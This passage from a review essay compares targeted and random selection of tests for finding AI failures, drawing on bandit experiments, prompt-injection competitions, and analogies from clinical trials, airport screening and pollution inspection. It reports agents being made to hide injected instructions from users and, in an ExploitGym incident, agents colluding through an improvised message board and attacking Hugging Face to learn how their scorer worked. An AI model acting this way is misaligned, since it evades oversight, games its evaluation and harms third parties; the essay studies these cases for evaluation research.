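| Uniform | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Random | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| Failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

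At 50 trials, learning from failures raised the result from 25% to 66.5% without impact scores. Adding the scores raised it to 82%, and Thompson sampling with scenario features raised it to 86%. Learning during the test therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, and written judgement about impact accounts for about a quarter. The split is approximate because nobody tested the impact scores without the failure rates.

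The scenario features helped only at 50 and 100 trials, when most scenarios had few results of their own. At 300 trials, Thompson sampling did much better than the risk-aware rule, which chooses at random one time in ten however many trials it has run.

Failures were common in this experiment. The reported costs imply that uniform choice found a failure in about 22 of 50 trials and Thompson sampling with features in about 44, a lift of 2 where the maximum possible was 2.3. The severity-weighted lift was higher, at 3.5 out of a possible 4, because the failures Thompson sampling found had an average impact of 4.9, compared with 2.9 for uniform choice.

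Each failure counts in full, even when the same scenario has failed before. With only 50 trials, a rule could use the whole budget rerunning a handful of scenarios that nearly always fail. An evaluator who wants a list of separate flaws to repair would learn little from repeated failures of the same scenario. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied or more useful ones.

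Trials of the 24 scenarios with no recorded failures are counted as wasted. These scenarios took up 34% of the first 50 trials under uniform choice, but only 2.8% under Thompson sampling with features. However, each scenario has only 6 to 17 recorded trials, and a scenario that fails once in 100 runs would have an 84% to 94% chance of showing no failure in that many. Some of the avoided scenarios could therefore have rare, unrecorded failures.

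The impact scores run only from 1 to 5, so the experiment had no heavy tail of harm. The same formula could handle one if the scores were right. A scenario with an impact score of 1,000 would still have an average product of about 19 after 50 clean runs, while no other scenario could exceed 5, so the rule would run it in most of 50 trials. But if someone had wrongly given that scenario a score of 1, the rule would hardly ever run it. With a heavy tail, the result would therefore depend much more on the assigned impact scores than it did here.

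A program can also search for new test cases instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that guided search outperformed random testing in most comparisons, with failure rates up to five times as high.

### Predicting difficulty before any runs

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared random sampling with 13 other ways of choosing which tasks to test a system on before seeing any of its results. They used ten public benchmarks for AI agents, with published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark, so they could count the failures that each choice of tasks would have found.

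In one of the most successful rules, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) read each task and rated several aspects of its difficulty from 1 to 4, without seeing how any agent had done. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the 100 tasks the model rated hardest contained a median of 53 failures per agent, while a random 100 contained about 27, a lift of 1.9. On the other nine benchmarks, the lift ranged from about 1.1 to 1.5. Typical failure rates on those benchmarks were between 33% and 77%, which left less room to improve on random selection.

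Hard tasks also cost more to run, so equal numbers of tests don't always mean equal budgets. The 100 tasks rated hardest cost about $80 and the random 100 about $45, so the two methods found nearly the same number of failures per dollar. Adding the $8 for rating all 500 tasks would erase the remaining difference for a single agent, though an evaluator can reuse the ratings for later agents. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark in several programming languages, choosing the tasks rated hardest found 26 failures for $61 and random choice found 19 for $37, so random choice found more per dollar.

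Choosing the tasks whose wording differed most from each other usually found fewer failures than choosing at random. The difficulty ratings also gave poor estimates of an agent's overall success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate from the tasks rated hardest was off by 26 percentage points, compared with 3 for a random sample. Reporting a targeted sample's failure rate as the system's would make the system look much worse than it is.

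Targeting does not always help much. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tested language models that explain the decisions of other systems. In 220 comparisons, the prioritised test cases were harder than random ones 75 times, easier 61 times and equally hard 84 times. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested 17 models that classify computer code and found that a model's own uncertainty helped to locate its failures early, but the results varied a lot between tasks and models.

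The measure of success can also change which selection rule looks best. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) compares three samples of 100 recorded conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. One sample was random, another contained long conversations, and a program chose the third by looking for signs of trouble or success, such as repeated requests, failed actions or thanks from the customer. Three expert annotators read all 300 in mixed order without knowing how each had been selected. By majority vote, they found 82 of the program's choices useful for improving the agent, compared with 74 of the long conversations and 54 of the random ones. But the long conversations included the most failures, with 70, compared with 52 in the program's sample and 37 in the random one.

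This experiment comes close to a matched comparison because the samples were the same size and the same readers reviewed them without knowing the selection rule. However, the program chose which finished conversations to read rather than which tests to run.

### When failures are truly rare

The failures in most of these experiments were common enough for random testing to find many of them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied much rarer failures, in AI agents trained to drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more episodes than it took to train the agent.

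Because so few failures give a predictor almost nothing to learn from, Uesato and colleagues trained theirs on weaker versions of the same agent, saved earlier in its training, which failed far more often. To find a failure, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran only the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. In the median case, the search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Even with the 70 minutes spent training the predictor included, the humanoid search was 61 times faster than random testing.

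These gains depend on weaker agents failing in ways related to how the final agent fails. A simpler method, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, often beat random testing too. But it found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those cases but still failed in others. A red team working from a list of past incidents could miss remaining failures in the same way if the developer has already fixed everything on the list.

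Uesato and colleagues also point out that an evaluator can run random testing alongside the targeted method. Even if the predictor is useless, this takes at most twice as long as random testing alone. Their results show that targeting can make rare failures much easier to find, but both tasks used simple simulations in which a program could compare many starting conditions with little computation. The results don't show that the same gain is possible for language models, whose inputs are far more varied.

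### Using other models' failures

Evaluators of a new model often have results from older ones. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) used such results to choose tasks. Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, with results for 18 models, and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models had failed. A program then grouped these tasks into 25 clusters, mainly by which models failed them. A mathematics problem and a science question could be in the same cluster if the same models got both wrong.

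To test the method, Saban left out one model at a time and built the clusters from the other 17. The program then chose a small number of tasks spread across the clusters and used the left-out model's results on them to rank its weaknesses. Saban compared that ranking with the true one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Tasks chosen | Random choice | Spread across clusters |
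|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 250 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The clusters helped most at 50 tasks and hardly at all at 25. The score of 0.81 may be partly luck, since doubling the number of tasks lowered it to 0.74. With 500 tasks, choosing the ones with the most uncertain results gave a perfect ranking, well ahead of the clusters. The experiment measures how well a few tasks reveal the order of a model's weaknesses, not how many failures they expose or how severe those failures are.

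Saban applied the same clustering to 630 recorded attacks on AI agents. For one type of attack, the success rates reported by an AI judge differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rates at which the agents actually executed the attack. A targeting rule trained on such a judge's reports would select the wrong scenarios to test.

Saban also used the results of the most similar older model to predict which clusters a new model would mostly fail. Given one cluster that the new model mostly failed and another that it mostly passed, this method rated the first as riskier 88% of the time. This is useful evidence that weaknesses carry over between models, though the program was choosing which tasks to give a model, not which model to test. The clusters leave out tasks that all four leading models passed, so if a new model fails in a way that none of them did, the method assigns no tests to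 that kind of failure.

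## How well human experts foresee where AI systems fail

AI failures follow patterns that programs can use but people may not see in advance. Nobody appears to have published a matched comparison of expert and random selection of AI models, so the evidence about human foresight is indirect. It comes from studies in which people make predictions and from records of what red-teamers have found.

An expert's advantage over random selection also depends on how predictable the system's failures are. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other performs better on average but fails unpredictably. An expert who tests at night will find the first system's failures sooner than random testing would. With the second system, even a highly skilled expert would do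 no better than random testing.

### Predicting right and wrong answers

Experts can sometimes tell which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) presents 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts predicted about 20% of the results correctly, and AI models between 14% and 26%. The experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% for the results they considered least predictable to about 80% for those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated the result.

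If the experts' overall accuracy was 20% and their accuracy in the lowest group was 5%, at most about a fifth of their predictions were in the group with 80% accuracy. A panel that could judge its own reliability similarly well might be worth following for a small part of a pool of AI models, and it could identify that part. But these experts were predicting the outcomes of experiments in their own sciences, so the result doesn't show that they, or anyone else, can tell which tasks an AI model will get wrong.

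People have done worse at predicting AI models. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Carlini in which people did only slightly better than random guessing at predicting the performance of GPT-4, released in 2023. They also cite a report by Bansal and colleagues that people could not reliably anticipate the failures of an AI software engineer. A slight edge can still be useful when harm is heavy-tailed, but predicting whether an answer is correct differs from predicting how much damage a wrong one would do.

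Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use what they have seen of a model to predict how it will do on other questions. Participants in an online survey first estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in standard tests of language models.

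In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change someone's mind. They found that a small language model could predict from the text of the questions when people would revise their estimates, which means people generalise in consistent ways. If experts share these habits, asking more experts won't remove the resulting errors.

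These habits can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may reasonably trust it with single-variable problems, which it gets wrong. The first model doesn't make these mistakes because nobody asks it to do calculus.

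The survey suggested that this happens with real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better than smaller ones when mistakes had minor consequences, but worse when the consequences were serious, because people became overconfident about the largest models after seeing very little of their work. A red team could make the same error by skipping a task because the model had already handled something harder. However, the participants were members of the public rather than AI experts, and the models are now old.

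### Failures on easy tasks

Much newer models still make mistakes that are surprising given their other abilities. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three close variants. People answered the original prompts correctly 91% of the time, typically in about a minute.

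The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. But when Kelly and colleagues gave the models four tries at each of the four prompts in a family and required all 16 answers to be correct, those five passed an average of 85.8% of the families. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being correct, a model would pass only about 61% of the families (0.97^16). The errors were therefore concentrated in a minority of families, which makes targeting easier if someone knows which families they are. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

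Kelly and colleagues started from mistakes that users had reported on social media and wrote new prompts to test the same abilities, so they did not find these weaknesses by foresight alone. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks, or how often the prompt writers correctly predicted failures.

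The benchmark's prompt writers started with 321 prompts that had made a model fail, and for 315 of them they managed to write four variants that also caused at least one failure. This suggests that people can find more failures similar to one they already know about, at least when they can test each attempt on several models. People were worse at judging what others find easy. Reviewers had classified all 315 prompts as easy for humans, but for 64 of them, fewer than three out of four people answered correctly. Some of those prompts may have been ambiguous.

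Experts looking for dangerous abilities would have little reason to test whether a model can count mugs. A random sample of ordinary use would include more such tasks. Most errors on them do no harm, so finding more wouldn't necessarily help an evaluator who cares about severe failures. But the same weakness could matter a great deal in a system that reads medical images or industrial gauges, and an expert who knows where people use the model might think to test it there.

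### What red-teaming competitions found

Competitions provide far more data about people who are trying to cause failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long public contest in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower successor in which participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it.

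A third set of records comes from Crucible, a platform run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to break into AI systems built as puzzles. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition | Crucible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 | 1,674 |
| Targets | 22 models, 44 scenarios | 13 models, 41 scenarios | 30 challenges |
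| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 | 214,271 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 | 4,214 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because each contest defined an attempt and a success differently. The counts also include some mistakes by automated judges. In the 2025 competition, for example, one participant had to make an agent answer in French, which its instructions forbade, and was credited with a success for asking the agent to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times.

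All 22 models in the 2025 competition failed in every kind of behaviour that participants targeted. If a model counts as a failure when it breaks even once, expert and random selection would both have produced groups with a 100% failure rate. With this much testing, the choice of model can only affect how soon failures appear, how often they occur and how much harm they do.

The models differed in how often they failed. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator who had known in advance that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the highest attack success rate could have tested only that model and achieved 2.7 times the overall rate. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

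Developers use capability as a main criterion for deciding what to test, but it was a poor guide to these differences. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on a difficult science test. More capable models were slightly harder to break (a correlation of −0.31), but with only 13 models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. Zou and colleagues also found little connection between capability and resistance to attack. A model's developer was a better guide, since the Claude and GPT models generally resisted attacks better than the others.

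This is evidence against using capability to predict which agents an attacker can hijack. Capability could still predict harm, because a more capable agent could do more damage once hijacked, and the competitions counted successful attacks without measuring their consequences.

Testing a strong model can also reveal more about other models than testing a weak one. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, and they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator who chose the weakest model would get many successes per hour but might learn less about the other models.

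### How the successes were spread over people

In the 2026 competition, the top 50 participants made about 88% of the attempts, roughly 4,800 each, while the other 414 made about 80 each. The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the successes. If the same people led on both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and found more failures because they tried more often. They may still have been more skilled, if they spent more of their attempts on difficult targets.

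Single individuals made some of the most valuable discoveries. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. One person wrote all 63 successful attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The next three groups were each written entirely by one person, and these were three other people. If discoveries are this concentrated, a ten-person red team's results could depend heavily on whether it includes one of those people.

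Participation on Crucible was just as uneven. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer, while the most active user made 37,698, or almost 18% of the total. About 41% of users never solved a challenge. These users had chosen to spend time on AI security puzzles, so interest in the subject does not guarantee skill at finding failures.

### Why these records can't show whether experts choose well

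The competition organisers chose which scenarios to test before anyone took part. In 2026 they designed the scenarios with AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, and included none drawn at random from real deployments. The results therefore measure how often attacks succeed in scenarios that experts consider important. They can't show how often the same people would have succeeded in other scenarios, which is the comparison needed to calculate lift.

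Participants then chose which targets to attack, and their reasons affect the results. Prizes in the 2025 competition depended partly on the total number of successful attacks, which rewarded people for returning to easy targets. On Crucible, many people instead worked on the hardest challenge, which drew 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total. Only 0.03% of those attempts succeeded. Without that challenge, the overall success rate would have been about 2.6% instead of 2.0%. A skilled user who concentrated on it would have a lower success rate than a beginner who tried only the easiest challenge.

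The organisers of the 2026 competition hid the models' names, so participants could not choose by reputation. They also listed the models in a different order for each participant, so the one that appeared first was effectively random. But participants could see how each model responded and switch whenever they liked, so they soon had reasons to prefer some over others. Comparing each person's results on the first model with those on later ones would not isolate the effect of choosing, because participants would also have had more practice by then.

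In the best-known result from Crucible, users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried when they wrote programs to send at least some of their attempts, compared with 47.6% when they typed everything by hand. Mulla and colleagues counted each user's work on one challenge as a single case. Of the 347 cases involving automation, the 160 that were purely automated succeeded 76.9% of the time, and the 187 that mixed automated and manual work succeeded 63.1% of the time.

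Users who automated their attacks still chose which challenge to attack and usually what kinds of prompt to send, so this does not show that random testing beats expert judgement. People who can automate attacks may also be better at solving the challenges by hand.

How Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to the problem. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a statistical model and AI judges for less obvious cases. Someone who gave up after a few tries would therefore usually count as a manual user, and the most persistent people would count as automated. If each request has a 2% chance of success, 10 requests have an 18% chance of solving a challenge and 1,000 are almost certain to solve it. Persistence alone could produce a large gap between the two groups. Mulla and colleagues also found that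 manual users were sometimes faster, taking about a fifth of the time on certain challenges.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, experts chose a dangerous area to test and a severe failure occurred there, but it wasn't the failure they were measuring. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models without some of the usual safeguards to see their full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment and prove it had succeeded by retrieving hidden data called a flag.

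METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents communicated through a message board they had improvised inside a software package server. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Most already knew how to work out the flags without solving the tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained the flags. These numbers are approximate because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and relied on AI agents to analyse much of the material.

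On the reading most favourable to expert triage, OpenAI had tested the right kind of model in the right area. Its experts considered cyberattacks one of the most serious risks, and the test produced a real cyberattack. A lottery that spread the same effort over all of the company's models and tests would have put less into that area. Experts can help by choosing where to test, even when they don't know what they will find.

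The less favourable reading is that the experts used the wrong criteria. ExploitGym measured whether agents could break into assigned software, while the serious failure was that they worked together without permission and attacked someone else's software. OpenAI's technical report also traces the behaviour to tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On May 8, an agent completing a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files and tried to break into the package server. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Both tasks were unintentionally impossible. A random sample of ordinary training runs might have included behaviour like this, although someone would still have had to read the transcripts and recognise its importance.

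Impossible tasks were also at the centre of the July attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A rule that told staff to watch agents working on unsolved tasks would have had a lift of about 4.2 for finding tasks on the board, close to the maximum of 4.5. The records needed for this rule existed before the incident, but nobody appears to have proposed it then, and it's easy to find a good rule in hindsight.

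People also misjudged the problem after they had seen signs of it. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server to communicate, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI repaired the server after an outage in early July, then resumed the tests. It did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20. In this case, people had more trouble judging how serious the evidence was than choosing where to look.

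In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she was very wrong about when the investigation began, even though she already knew that an attack had happened. For example, she thought that a few agents had escaped separately and that their goal was to steal answers. She based these guesses on early public reports, so they don't measure how well she would have predicted the attack beforehand.

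The incident can't be used to estimate lift, because OpenAI didn't run a randomly chosen test at the same scale. The ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents, reduced safeguards and many tasks that may have had no solution. Any of these could have made a severe failure more likely, and some would have done so in another subject area too. The case supports the experts' choice of subject area more than their choice of what to measure. Random selection would have had the same measurement problem if testers had recorded only whether each agent found its flag.

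## Inspectors' choices compared with random or matched choices in other fields

Researchers have compared targeted inspections with random or matched ones in clinical trials, airport security, pollution control and workplace safety. These fields are only analogies, so an AI evaluator can't assume the same lift. But most of the comparisons involve human inspectors making real choices, unlike the experiments in which programs chose prompts. They also show how much the result depends on what counts as a failure and on whether both groups get the same inspection.

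### Matched pairs of hospitals

The closest thing to a matched comparison comes from clinical trials. A large trial treats patients at many hospitals, called sites, and monitors visit them to check that staff follow the trial's rules. Visits are expensive, so some organisers use "triggered monitoring", in which they review each site's data centrally and send monitors to those with warning signs. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, tested whether this method picks the right sites to visit.

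The TEMPER study covered three UK cancer trials whose teams combined written rules with expert judgement to choose which sites to visit. The teams used 38 triggers. A computer checked 31 of them, such as missing data or a drug dose above the expected level, and staff set the other seven by hand, including one in each trial for "general concern" about a site. A site normally scored one point for each trigger it set off. Every three to six months, the teams reviewed the scores and usually chose the highest-scoring sites, but sometimes chose a site that worried them for another reason.

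For each of the 42 chosen sites, a program then selected a control site, favouring sites with a similar number of patients and a similar length of time in the trial and penalising them for every point on their trigger score. *Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites* (Diaz-Montana, Cragg and colleagues, 2019) explains the method. The controls were therefore sites that looked fairly safe on their trigger scores, not a random sample. They scored 0.8 on average, compared with 4.0 for the chosen sites.

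Monitors usually made the two visits in a pair within four weeks of each other and planned the same checks for both. They graded the more serious problems as Major or Critical. A Critical problem could seriously affect patients' rights or safety, or cast doubt on important data, and several Major problems could together be graded Critical. A problem counted only if the organisers did not already know about it. A committee reviewed every Major and Critical problem without knowing which sites the triggers had selected.

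| Visits that found at least one new problem of this kind | Chosen sites | Control sites | Ratio | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major or Critical | 88.1% | 81.0% | 1.1 | 7.1 (−8.3 to 22.5) |
| Major or Critical, excluding re-consent | 85.7% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 26.2 (8.0 to 44.4) |
| Major or Critical, excluding all consent problems | 69.0% | 45.2% | 1.5 | 23.8 (3.3 to 44.4) |
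| Critical | 36% | 19% | 1.9 | 17 (−2 to 35) |

The first row gives the study's main result, which shows no clear benefit from the triggers. But monitors found a serious problem at 81% of the control sites, so even a perfect selection rule could have produced a ratio of only about 1.2. Stenning and colleagues had expected to find problems at about 70% of the chosen sites and 40% of the controls.

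Most of the problems were in consent paperwork, and most of those concerned re-consent. For example, a patient had not promptly signed a new form after the organisers updated the information about side effects. Before anyone had analysed the results, the review committee recommended a second analysis that excluded the re-consent findings, so the decision was not a response to a disappointing outcome. In that analysis, the chosen sites were clearly worse than the controls.

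Monitors found Critical problems about twice as often at the chosen sites, but this comparison is based on only 23 visits, 15 in one group and 8 in the other. The problems were also less serious than the label suggests. Across all the visits in the study, 59% of the Critical findings were accumulations of lesser ones, and nothing the monitors found threatened patient safety or the results across a whole trial.

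The ratios in the table probably overstate the lift over random choice, because a random draw would sometimes pick high-scoring sites too. If a quarter of all sites resembled the chosen ones and the rest resembled the controls, a ratio of 1.9 for Critical problems would mean a lift of about 1.5.

The visits also differed slightly. At the chosen sites, monitors checked a median of 44 consent forms and three staff typically attended, compared with 35 forms and two staff at the control sites. Checking more forms gives more chances to find consent problems, but this can't explain the main pattern, since the gap between the groups was wider when the researchers excluded those problems. However, the monitors knew which kind of visit they were making, and the review committee could judge only what the monitors had written down.

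Only three kinds of trigger were even modestly associated with what the monitors found: slow answers to data queries, departures from the treatment rules, and general concern. Two other common triggers, recruiting many patients and returning forms late, did not clearly predict problems, and neither did the trial teams' own ratings of the sites. Sites had fewer problems when the research nurse handled more of the trial's tasks, which none of the triggers measured. The researchers tested many possible predictors without correcting for the number of tests, so any one of these associations could be due to chance. Still, the teams had been using their triggers to make real decisions without knowing which ones worked.

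### Airport passengers who faced different tests

A study of airport security reported much larger ratios than TEMPER, but its comparison was less fair. In its SPOT programme, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained officers to watch passengers at checkpoints for signs of stress, fear or deception. Each sign added points to a passenger's score. Passengers whose score reached a threshold were interviewed and searched, and officers called the police if it reached a higher one. TSA said officers observed the average passenger for less than 30 seconds, so they knew very little about the people they were judging.

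The Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, compared 23,265 passengers selected by these rules with 71,589 selected by lottery. The data came from 43 airports between December 2009 and October 2010. The department's *SPOT Referral Report Validation Study* (2011) used four outcomes to represent high-risk passengers: arrest, possession of a serious prohibited or illegal item, possession of fraudulent documents, and any combination of these.

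*Aviation Security* (2013), a critical review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the officers were between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome. Larry Willis, the study's programme manager, gave Congress a single figure of nine in the *Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis* (2011). He also estimated that about 1 in 750 ordinary travellers would count as high-risk on at least one measure, and that 1 in 10,000 would be arrested. At those rates, the random group would contain about 95 high-risk passengers but only about seven arrests, which would make a ratio based on arrests very imprecise even in a well-designed study.

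GAO considered the results inconclusive, partly because of uneven timing. The department was selecting too few passengers at random, so it added 18 airports more than seven months after the study began. As a result, 61% of the random group came from July to September 2010, compared with 33% of the officers' group. If fewer high-risk people travelled in those months, the officers would look better than they were. But timing alone can't explain a ratio of 4, because it would have produced a ratio of only about 1.7 even if no high-risk passengers had travelled in those three months. The change in the mix of airports could have raised the ratio further.

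The officers also knew which passengers the lottery had picked. Because they did both the selecting and the screening, they may have searched less carefully when they expected to find nothing. For careless searching alone to produce a fourfold difference, they would have had to miss three in every four high-risk passengers in the random group. If timing had already produced a ratio of 1.7, missing a little over half would have been enough.

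The arrest figures are also hard to compare because passengers selected for their behaviour began the interview with enough points to justify a search, while random passengers usually began with few or none. Officers called the police at the same total for both groups, so passengers selected for their behaviour needed far fewer additional points to reach it. Police arrested random passengers only for fraudulent documents or serious prohibited items, but most arrests in the other group were for other reasons, such as an outstanding warrant or public drunkenness. A random passenger with an outstanding warrant could easily have passed through without meeting the police.

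Some airports did not follow the lottery's rules. Officers at one called out numbers that seemed random to them, and some airports excluded types of passengers that local officials thought unreasonable to search. GAO notes that the excluded passengers may have been lower-risk than the others. If so, excluding them made the random group look riskier and reduced the officers' apparent advantage. A contractor checked only 17 of the 43 airports, and nine of those checks came in the last two months, too late to correct most of the data.

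Officers may have had some real lift for forged documents and illegal items, since each known bias would have to be large to explain the lowest ratio. But there's no good way to estimate the size of that lift. Other evidence gives little reason to expect much skill at reading behaviour. GAO examined reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people detected deception 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The department's study linked 14 of SPOT's 41 behavioural signs to higher risk. Lord (2013), in GAO testimony also titled *Aviation Security*, said that a roughly equal number were linked to lower risk, although GAO considered the underlying records unreliable.

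Selectors can also do better than random selection without using the skill they claim to have. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, where passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to be questioned further than passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that profiling explained the first result better than behaviour did.

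SPOT was meant to find people who threatened aviation, but none of its measured outcomes was terrorism. Someone with a forged passport may behave differently from someone planning an attack. GAO cites a 2008 report for the US Department of Defense that criticised other researchers for treating success at catching drug smugglers as success at catching terrorists.

*A Call for TSA Reform* (2011), a report by Republicans in the House of Representatives, cites an earlier GAO finding that 17 known terrorists had travelled through airports with the programme on 24 occasions. The programme had not caught any terrorists, but this is weak evidence about lift because officers searched so few passengers. They referred fewer than 100,000 passengers a year for searches, out of about 650 million who passed through the checkpoints of the participating airports, or roughly one in 6,500. With a lift of 50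 for terrorists, they would have searched them on about one trip in 130, and would still have had an 83% chance of missing all 24 trips.

An AI evaluator who can test only a tiny fraction of the pool has the same problem, because even very good experts would miss nearly all the dangerous cases.

### Random inspections added to a regulator's own

An experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India, comes closer to the question of severe failures because it separated ordinary violations from extreme ones. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, whose regional officers normally choose which plants to inspect. The officers make routine visits, process licence applications, follow up earlier violations and respond to complaints.

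Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) give more detail in a working paper with the same title. The experiment covered 960 plants with a high potential for pollution and ran for about two years from 2009. The board's regular officers could still inspect any plant they saw fit. In half of the plants, the board added inspections by new teams, assigned at random. Each of these plants was guaranteed at least one inspection a year and could get up to three more by lottery.

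| | Officers' choices only | Random inspections added |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per plant per year | 1.40 | 3.24 |
| Plants found above the legal limit, first year | – | roughly twice as many |
| Plants found above five times the limit, first year | 33 | 35 |
| Plants found above ten times the limit, first year | 12 | 10 |

The added random inspections found many more ordinary violators but almost no additional extreme ones. With about 480 plants in each group, chance could produce a difference of about 15 in the number of extreme polluters, so the true effect could be anything from about 14 fewer plants above five times the limit to about 18 more. That range is wide, but it excludes a doubling, which would have meant 33 more. The added inspections clearly did less to uncover extreme polluters than ordinary violators.

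This is probably because the officers already knew where most of the extreme polluters were. In the group left to their discretion, 44% of plants were inspected less than once a year, while some were inspected nine times. The plants inspected that often were typically severe violators. A random inspection of one of them might reveal extreme pollution, but it would not identify a polluter that the officers didn't already know about.

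The counts can't be turned into a lift because the experiment measured what random inspections added to the officers' choices, not what random inspections would have found alone. Both methods may also have missed some extreme polluters, because inspectors did not always take samples. Over the whole experiment, only 38% of plants in the first group had any pollution reading, and the added inspections raised that share by 21 percentage points.

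The two groups were treated much more fairly after inspection than in the airport study. In the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), Duflo and colleagues explain that the officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant was in. The researchers found no clear sign that these officials were more lenient with one group after similar findings. The groups also looked similar at the start, differing noticeably on one of 18 measures, about what chance would produce.

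To compare the officers' choices with a lottery, Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator and the plants respond to each other. In the model, the regulator can inspect a plant again, warn it, punish it or leave it alone, and the plant weighs the cost of cleaning up against the risk of a penalty. The researchers then simulated the same number of inspections under each method. In the simulations, inspections chosen by the officers reduced pollution three times as much as random ones.

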